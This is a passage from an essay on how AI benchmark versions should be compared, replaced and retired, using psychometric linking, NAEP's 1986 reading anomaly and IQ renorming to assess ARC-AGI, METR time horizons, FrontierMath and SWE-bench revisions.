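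The critique's own proposal is to rate agents' intelligence by how efficiently they achieve diverse goals in diverse worlds with little prior knowledge. The worlds could be simulated universes quite unlike ours, which would make them hard to train for. But this would only rank agents, with no threshold for AGI, so it would not settle whether any system is AGI.

Some people say that AGI has already arrived. All Global News' *François Chollet Launches Nonprofit for AGI Benchmarks* mentions an OpenAI employee who thought so around the start of 2025, defining AGI as AI that exceeds human performance in most tasks. Whether AI meets that definition depends on how one counts tasks. School and university exams contain thousands of questions that models answer better than most people do. Learning an unfamiliar video game could count as one task or as thousands, and the employee's claim might be true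 on one count and false on the other.

In the spring of 2026, Semafor reported that Nvidia's chief executive and the physicist who invented the term AGI had both recently said that AGI was here. At the time, the best models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games that members of the public worked out in a few minutes. The two men may have used AGI to mean, for example, the ability to do valuable work, in which case these scores would not count against their claim. But if AGI means the general learning ability of a person, the models of that spring did not have it, because they could not learn the games.

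## How benchmark versions should be compared, replaced and retired

Examiners in schools and universities regularly replace their tests because questions leak, subjects change, and every sitting of a college entrance test needs a new paper. Candidates rarely accuse them of moving the goalposts, because the examiners work out what score on the old paper a score on the new one would match. Testing specialists call this linking, and it only works if the two versions share some test-takers or some questions.

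### Linking through shared test-takers or shared questions

The simplest method is to give both versions to the same group. Two scores count as equivalent if they are equally far from the group's average, measured in standard deviations. If x is a score on the old version, μ an average and σ a standard deviation, the equivalent score on the new version is

y = μ(new) + [σ(new) / σ(old)] × (x − μ(old)).

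Suppose the same group averages 70% on the old version, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and 50% on the new one, with a standard deviation of 15. The old pass mark was 85%, which is 1.5 standard deviations above the average. The equivalent mark on the new version is 50 + 1.5 × 15, or 72.5%. An examiner who leaves the mark at 85% raises the standard, because 85% on the new version is equivalent to about 93% on the old.

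When different groups take the two versions, examiners include some of the same questions in both. If the second group does better on the shared questions, it is the stronger group, and the examiners allow for this before they compare the other questions. Large testing programmes usually do this with an item response model, which gives the chance that a person answers a question correctly. In the two-parameter version, this chance is

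P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger people from weaker ones. A person whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With a = 1, a person whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. The scale has no natural zero, so two separate analyses may assign different difficulties to the same question. If the shared questions' difficulties average 0.2 in the old analysis and −0.3 in the new one, with the same spread, the examiners add 0.5 to every ability in the new analysis.

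The formulas for linking scores on two tests always produce an answer, even when it is meaningless. In 2000 the psychometricians Neil Dorans and Paul Holland listed the conditions under which scores on two tests are interchangeable. Two of the conditions are that the tests must measure the same ability and that the link must be the same whichever group of test-takers the examiners use to calculate it.

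### The US reading scores of 1986

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils to track what children of a given age know. Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) reported in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* that reading scores fell steeply among 9- and 17-year-olds between 1984 and 1986, while those of 13-year-olds rose slightly. They ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control, but could not identify the cause. A panel of experts blamed changes in the test's design and administration. Rothman (1988) reported in *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design* that one member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, disagreed and thought the declines were real.

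Officials withheld the comparison and tested more pupils in 1988. The resulting study, *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990), found that reading had declined slightly between 1984 and 1986 and then recovered, and that most of the apparent collapse probably had another cause. The assessors had asked the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986, according to *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990). Zwick, Beaton and colleagues concluded, "When measuring change, do not change the measure", but acknowledged that nobody fully understood the 1986 results.

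The shared questions were meant to make the two years comparable, but changing what surrounded them was apparently enough to spoil the comparison. NAEP's *Context Effects* explains that the model could not correct for this because it assumes that a pupil's chance of success depends only on ability and the question itself, not on the question's position, its neighbours or the time allowed. The harness similarly affects scores on ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the same games depending on the harness used.

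NAEP responded by running two assessments. The main one changes as teaching changes, and the other, called the long-term trend, keeps the same booklets and procedures. One weakness of this arrangement, which Kolen describes in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, is that an unchanged question can become easier. NAEP asked pupils about acid rain in four assessments between 1978 and 1988, and more of them knew the answer over time, presumably because acid rain was in the news rather than because they had become better at science. Questions can also go out of date. Haertel (2016) notes in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* that the objectives for the 1972–73 mathematics assessment included using a slide rule.

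*NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022) describes a "fundamental tension" between keeping a test up to date and keeping its scores comparable. Running both a main assessment and a trend assessment does not remove the tension, because the two show slightly different trends. Kolen reports that high school pupils' writing improved more on the main assessment than on the trend assessment.

When NAEP had to update even the trend assessment, in 2004, it used the old and new procedures side by side for one round. Haertel says the results differed by only a few points. Testers call this a bridge study. It is the best model for replacing an AI benchmark because it measures the effect of the change before anybody relies on the new scores.

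### Why IQ tests keep getting harder

An IQ of 100 is the average result for people of the same age. Every couple of decades, publishers test a new sample and reset the average to 100. In 1984 the political scientist James Flynn collected 73 studies in which the same people had taken an older and a newer test. They generally scored lower on the newer one, because its comparison group was better at the questions. Flynn calculated that the average American had gained 13.8 points between 1932 and 1978. An average American in 1978 would therefore have scored about 114 by the 1932 standard.

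Publishers had made a score of 100 much harder to earn, but this was consistent with the purpose of an IQ score, which is only to compare a person with others of their own time. Problems start when someone applies a fixed threshold to a changing standard. In 2002 the US Supreme Court barred the execution of people with an intellectual disability, and a score of about 70 or below is part of the usual diagnosis. Lawyers have since argued over whether courts should adjust scores from tests with outdated norms, because a few points can decide whether a prisoner may be executed.

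In April 2026 the makers changed the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3, which was also a kind of renorming, though it made the standard easier. Flynn could measure the size of each change because the same people had taken both tests, but ARC-AGI's published human averages come from separate groups.

### How other AI benchmarks handle revisions

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, has done the most careful revision of an AI measure. The measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the time a person needs for a task, then finds the point where the chance is 50%. The curve resembles the item response model, except that METR bases a task's difficulty on human working time instead of estimating it from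 the models' results.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) replaced a set of 170 tasks with one of 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and corrected others, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. It then retested 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, although neither model had changed.

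Combining the old figure for GPT-4 with the new one for GPT-5 would suggest that time horizons grew 25-fold between the two models. The increase is 16-fold using only the old figures and 59-fold using only the new ones. These estimates have wide margins of error, but the comparison shows why METR had to run the old models again. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

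METR also ran a small bridge study when it changed the software in which models do the tasks. It tested five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps both editions available under separate version numbers, so readers can see which one a figure belongs to.

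METR could not rerun every old model, partly because some were no longer available. ARC-AGI has the same problem with the unreleased o3-preview, whose score on version 2 will probably always be an estimate. When pupils leave school, an examiner can test another group of the same age, but no other model can stand in for one that has been withdrawn.

Other benchmarks were revised to fix errors. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems maintained by Epoch AI, a research institute. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected edition after finding errors that affected 42% of the problems, and the hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. The best score on the original version of that tier was about 5% in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version in September 2026. Most of that rise must be real, but part of it could come from the corrections. Only running the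 older models on the corrected problems would show how much.

OpenAI went further and withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped to create. The benchmark asks for repairs to 500 real problems from software projects and checks them with automatic tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4%, or about 82, had tests that could reject a correct repair. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. It stopped treating the benchmark as a useful measure of coding ability, and later in 2026 it also withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro, a harder alternative.

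OpenAI sells some of the models tested, so it had an interest in showing that flaws in the benchmark caused their failures. It checked only problems that models failed, so it could find tests that rejected good repairs but would miss many that accepted bad ones. Still, this kind of audit would be useful for ARC-AGI-1, where the ten models tied at 98.5% probably all fail the same one or two tasks. Those tasks may be very hard or may contain mistakes.

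Some revisions are meant to stop developers from training for the test. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, rebuilt its index so that laboratories could not train on most of it.

The Epoch Capabilities Index tries to make individual revisions matter less by putting many benchmarks on one scale. Ho and colleagues described the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). They use a formula like the item response model, with a whole benchmark in place of a question:

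expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how quickly scores on the benchmark rise with capability. Two models can appear on the same scale without sharing a test, as long as the tests they took are connected by other models that took several benchmarks. Epoch places GPT-4 at about 126, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra at 167. The index uses one number for everything a model can do, so if one model is better at mathematics and another at exploring games, it averages out the difference.

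### Linking the first two versions of ARC-AGI

Enough models have scores on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 to link the two versions in the same way. The results ARC Prize has published since June 2026 include both scores for 37 models. Dividing the share of tasks a model solved by the share it failed gives its odds of solving a task on each version. If both versions separate stronger models from weaker ones equally sharply, the ratio between a model's two odds depends only on how much harder ARC-AGI-2 is.

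Among the 23 models that scored between 50% and 97% on the first version, the odds of solving a task were typically about one-sixth as high on the second. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 solved 89% of the first version, or odds of about 8 to 1. Dividing by six gives about 1.35 to 1, or 57%, and it actually scored 61.3% on the second.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2, predicted | ARC-AGI-2, actual |
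|---|---|---|---|
| Beam 1.0 | 74.0% | 32% | 23.5% |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 84.5% | 47% | 49.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 57% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 74% | 72.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 82% | 83.9% |
| Released o3, medium effort (2025) | 53% | 16% | 3.0% |

This rule fits all 37 models to within 14 percentage points, using a single number for how much harder the second version is. The fit is rough, and the number comes from the same models, but it is close enough to change how one reads the drop between the versions. Beam's and Sonnet's losses are similar on the odds scale, even though Beam lost two-thirds of its score and Sonnet lost about an eighth. A harder test of the same ability would produce this pattern, so it gives little support to the claim by Vahdati and colleagues that the drop reveals a fundamental limitation.

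The link also shows that the makers raised the standard for the grand prize by keeping its pass mark at 85%. For these models, 85% on the first version corresponds to about 48% on the second, and 85% on the second corresponds to about 97% on the first. Nobody had promised that the two marks would be equivalent, but a contestant who assumed they were would have greatly underestimated how much harder the second was to reach.

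In the last row of the table, the released o3 scored 3.0% on the second version, although the rule predicts 16%. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which had almost the same score as o3 on the first version, reached 10.3% on the second in July 2026. The link therefore depends on which models one uses, so it fails the condition that it should be the same for every group.

The second version may have become easier relative to the first for the same reason the acid rain question did. Its public tasks had been online for more than a year by the summer of 2026, and developers could train on similar ones. Newer models may also be better at a kind of reasoning that the first version hardly tests. Testers can't separate these explanations using the scores, so they should make such a link soon after a new version appears and check it regularly.

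### When a new version should not be linked

No such formula can convert scores between ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. A conversion has to keep models in the same order, but GPT-5.6 beats Claude Sonnet 5.5 on ARC-AGI-2 and trails far behind it on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-3 also gives credit for using few actions, and its results depend on the harness. Fitting a curve through these scores would produce conversions with no clear meaning.

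This is a good argument against requiring every new version to link to the old one. Kolen similarly points out that if NAEP's main assessment also had to maintain the long-term trend, the testers would have to restrict changes to it tightly. If every version of ARC-AGI had to link to the previous one, its makers could have written harder grid puzzles indefinitely, but they could not have tested whether a model can explore a game without instructions. Similarly, a driving school has to test learners on the road, and nobody expects a formula to convert written-test marks into driving marks.

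But the driving school does not call its road test "Written Test 3". The name ARC-AGI-3 and the charts that show all three versions together suggest a single scale of increasing difficulty. If the third version measures a different ability, critics can't say that the makers raised the standard for the old one, and the makers can't present the fall from about 69% on the second version to under 1% on the third as a measure of how much harder the task became. The makers could avoid both mistakes by giving a test of a new ability its own name and reporting its scores separately.

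### Rules for replacing a version, and how ARC-AGI does

The cases above suggest six rules. The first two, keeping old versions running and testing old models on new versions, let people tell a change in the test from a change in the models. The other four limit how freely test-makers can choose the tasks, the scoring, what counts as a pass and when the series ends.

| Rule | What can go wrong without it | ARC-AGI |
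|---|---|---|
| State before release what a pass will and will not show | The makers can decide what a pass means after seeing who passed | Fair |
| Keep old versions running | No new model can connect the versions | Good |
| Test old models on the new version | A harder test looks like a weakness in new models, or an easier one like progress | Good for version 2, fair for version 3 |
| Publish how many candidate tasks current AI already solves | The choice of tasks can create the gap | Poor |
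| Fix the scoring before launch and number any later change | Scores under different rules carry the same name | Fair |
| Set a condition for ending the series | The search for failures can go on indefinitely | Poor |

On the first rule, the makers have explained well what a pass would not show, but less well what it would. Their definition of success for version 3 was an improvement, although no commercial model can satisfy it as written. Before releasing a fourth version, they should name some work outside the test that they expect a passing model to do and current models to fail at. Others could then check whether the new test measures anything that matters outside it.

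ARC Prize follows the second rule better than most test-makers. All 38 models on its results page since June 2026 have a score on version 2, and 37 have one on version 1. The old versions no longer separate the strongest models, but they still separate weaker ones, such as Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which scored 22.7% on version 1 and 1.9% on version 2. ARC Prize also ran the contests on versions 2 and 3 at the same time in 2026. Ending the version 2 contest after that year is reasonable, because the test can still be useful for comparison without a prize.

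Testing old models on new versions is easy if the makers do it while the models are still available. They ran the winners of the 2020 and 2024 contests on version 2, which gave readers a direct comparison. The record for version 3 has more gaps, with scores for only 19 of the 38 models and none for strong models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1.

ARC Prize's report on GPT-6 Astra included a bridge study of the two harnesses, in which ARC Prize ran the model on both at every level of effort. ARC Prize did not run an older model such as GPT-5.6 with the new harness, so nobody can yet say exactly how much of the rise from 7.8% to 99.9% came from the better model.

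The fourth rule matters most for ARC-AGI, and the makers have followed it worst. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that they tested 414 candidate games on people, but not how many of those games AI could already play. Suppose the best model of March 2026 had scored about 1% on all the candidates that people could finish. Selection would then have had almost no effect on the score of under 1% on the final games. If the model had scored 40% on those candidates, selection would have created most of the gap. Publishing its actual score on them would show which case is closer to the truth, without revealing anything about the hidden games.

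The cost is small for an organisation that offers $2 million in prizes. At about $315 a game, the price of Astra's run at maximum effort with the new harness, testing one model on all 414 candidates would cost about $130,000. A random sample of 50 would cost about $16,000 and would estimate the share of games solved to within roughly 14 percentage points. The foundation already has an independent academic panel to audit how it verifies scores, introduced when ARC Prize announced that five AI laboratories would sponsor ARC-AGI-3. The panel could also check the count. An outside check is especially useful here because companies whose models are tested help pay for the benchmark.

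The fifth rule allows corrections. When FrontierMath's owners found errors, leaving them in place would have been worse than breaking the series of scores. But a correction should come with a new version number, and the owners should rescore old results under the new rules. When ARC-AGI's makers revised the scoring in April 2026, they recalculated the launch scores and published a list of changes. They kept the name ARC-AGI-3, though, so the same run of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has two different "ARC-AGI-3 scores". METR avoids this confusion simply by using the labels 1.0 and 1.1. The missing harness labels on ARC Prize's results page are a more serious fault, because a change of harness moved Astra's score by 37 points, while the April revision moved the leading scores by a fraction of a point.

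The last rule does not apply to every series. NAEP has run since 1969 and need not end, because it describes what pupils know and its owners do not use it to deny that pupils have reached some final goal. ARC-AGI's makers do use failures on their tests as evidence that AGI has not arrived, so they need to say at what point the tests would stop providing that evidence. Chollet's condition, that nobody can create tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, is the right idea but sets no numerical threshold.

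Each time ARC-AGI's makers develop a new version, they could report the share of candidate tasks that both ordinary people and the best existing model can solve. If that share rose from 5% to 50% to 95% over three versions, it would show that suitable tasks were running out. The makers could commit in advance to ending the series if the share stays above 95% for two versions in a row, provided they had kept looking for new kinds of task and had recorded the ideas they rejected on paper.
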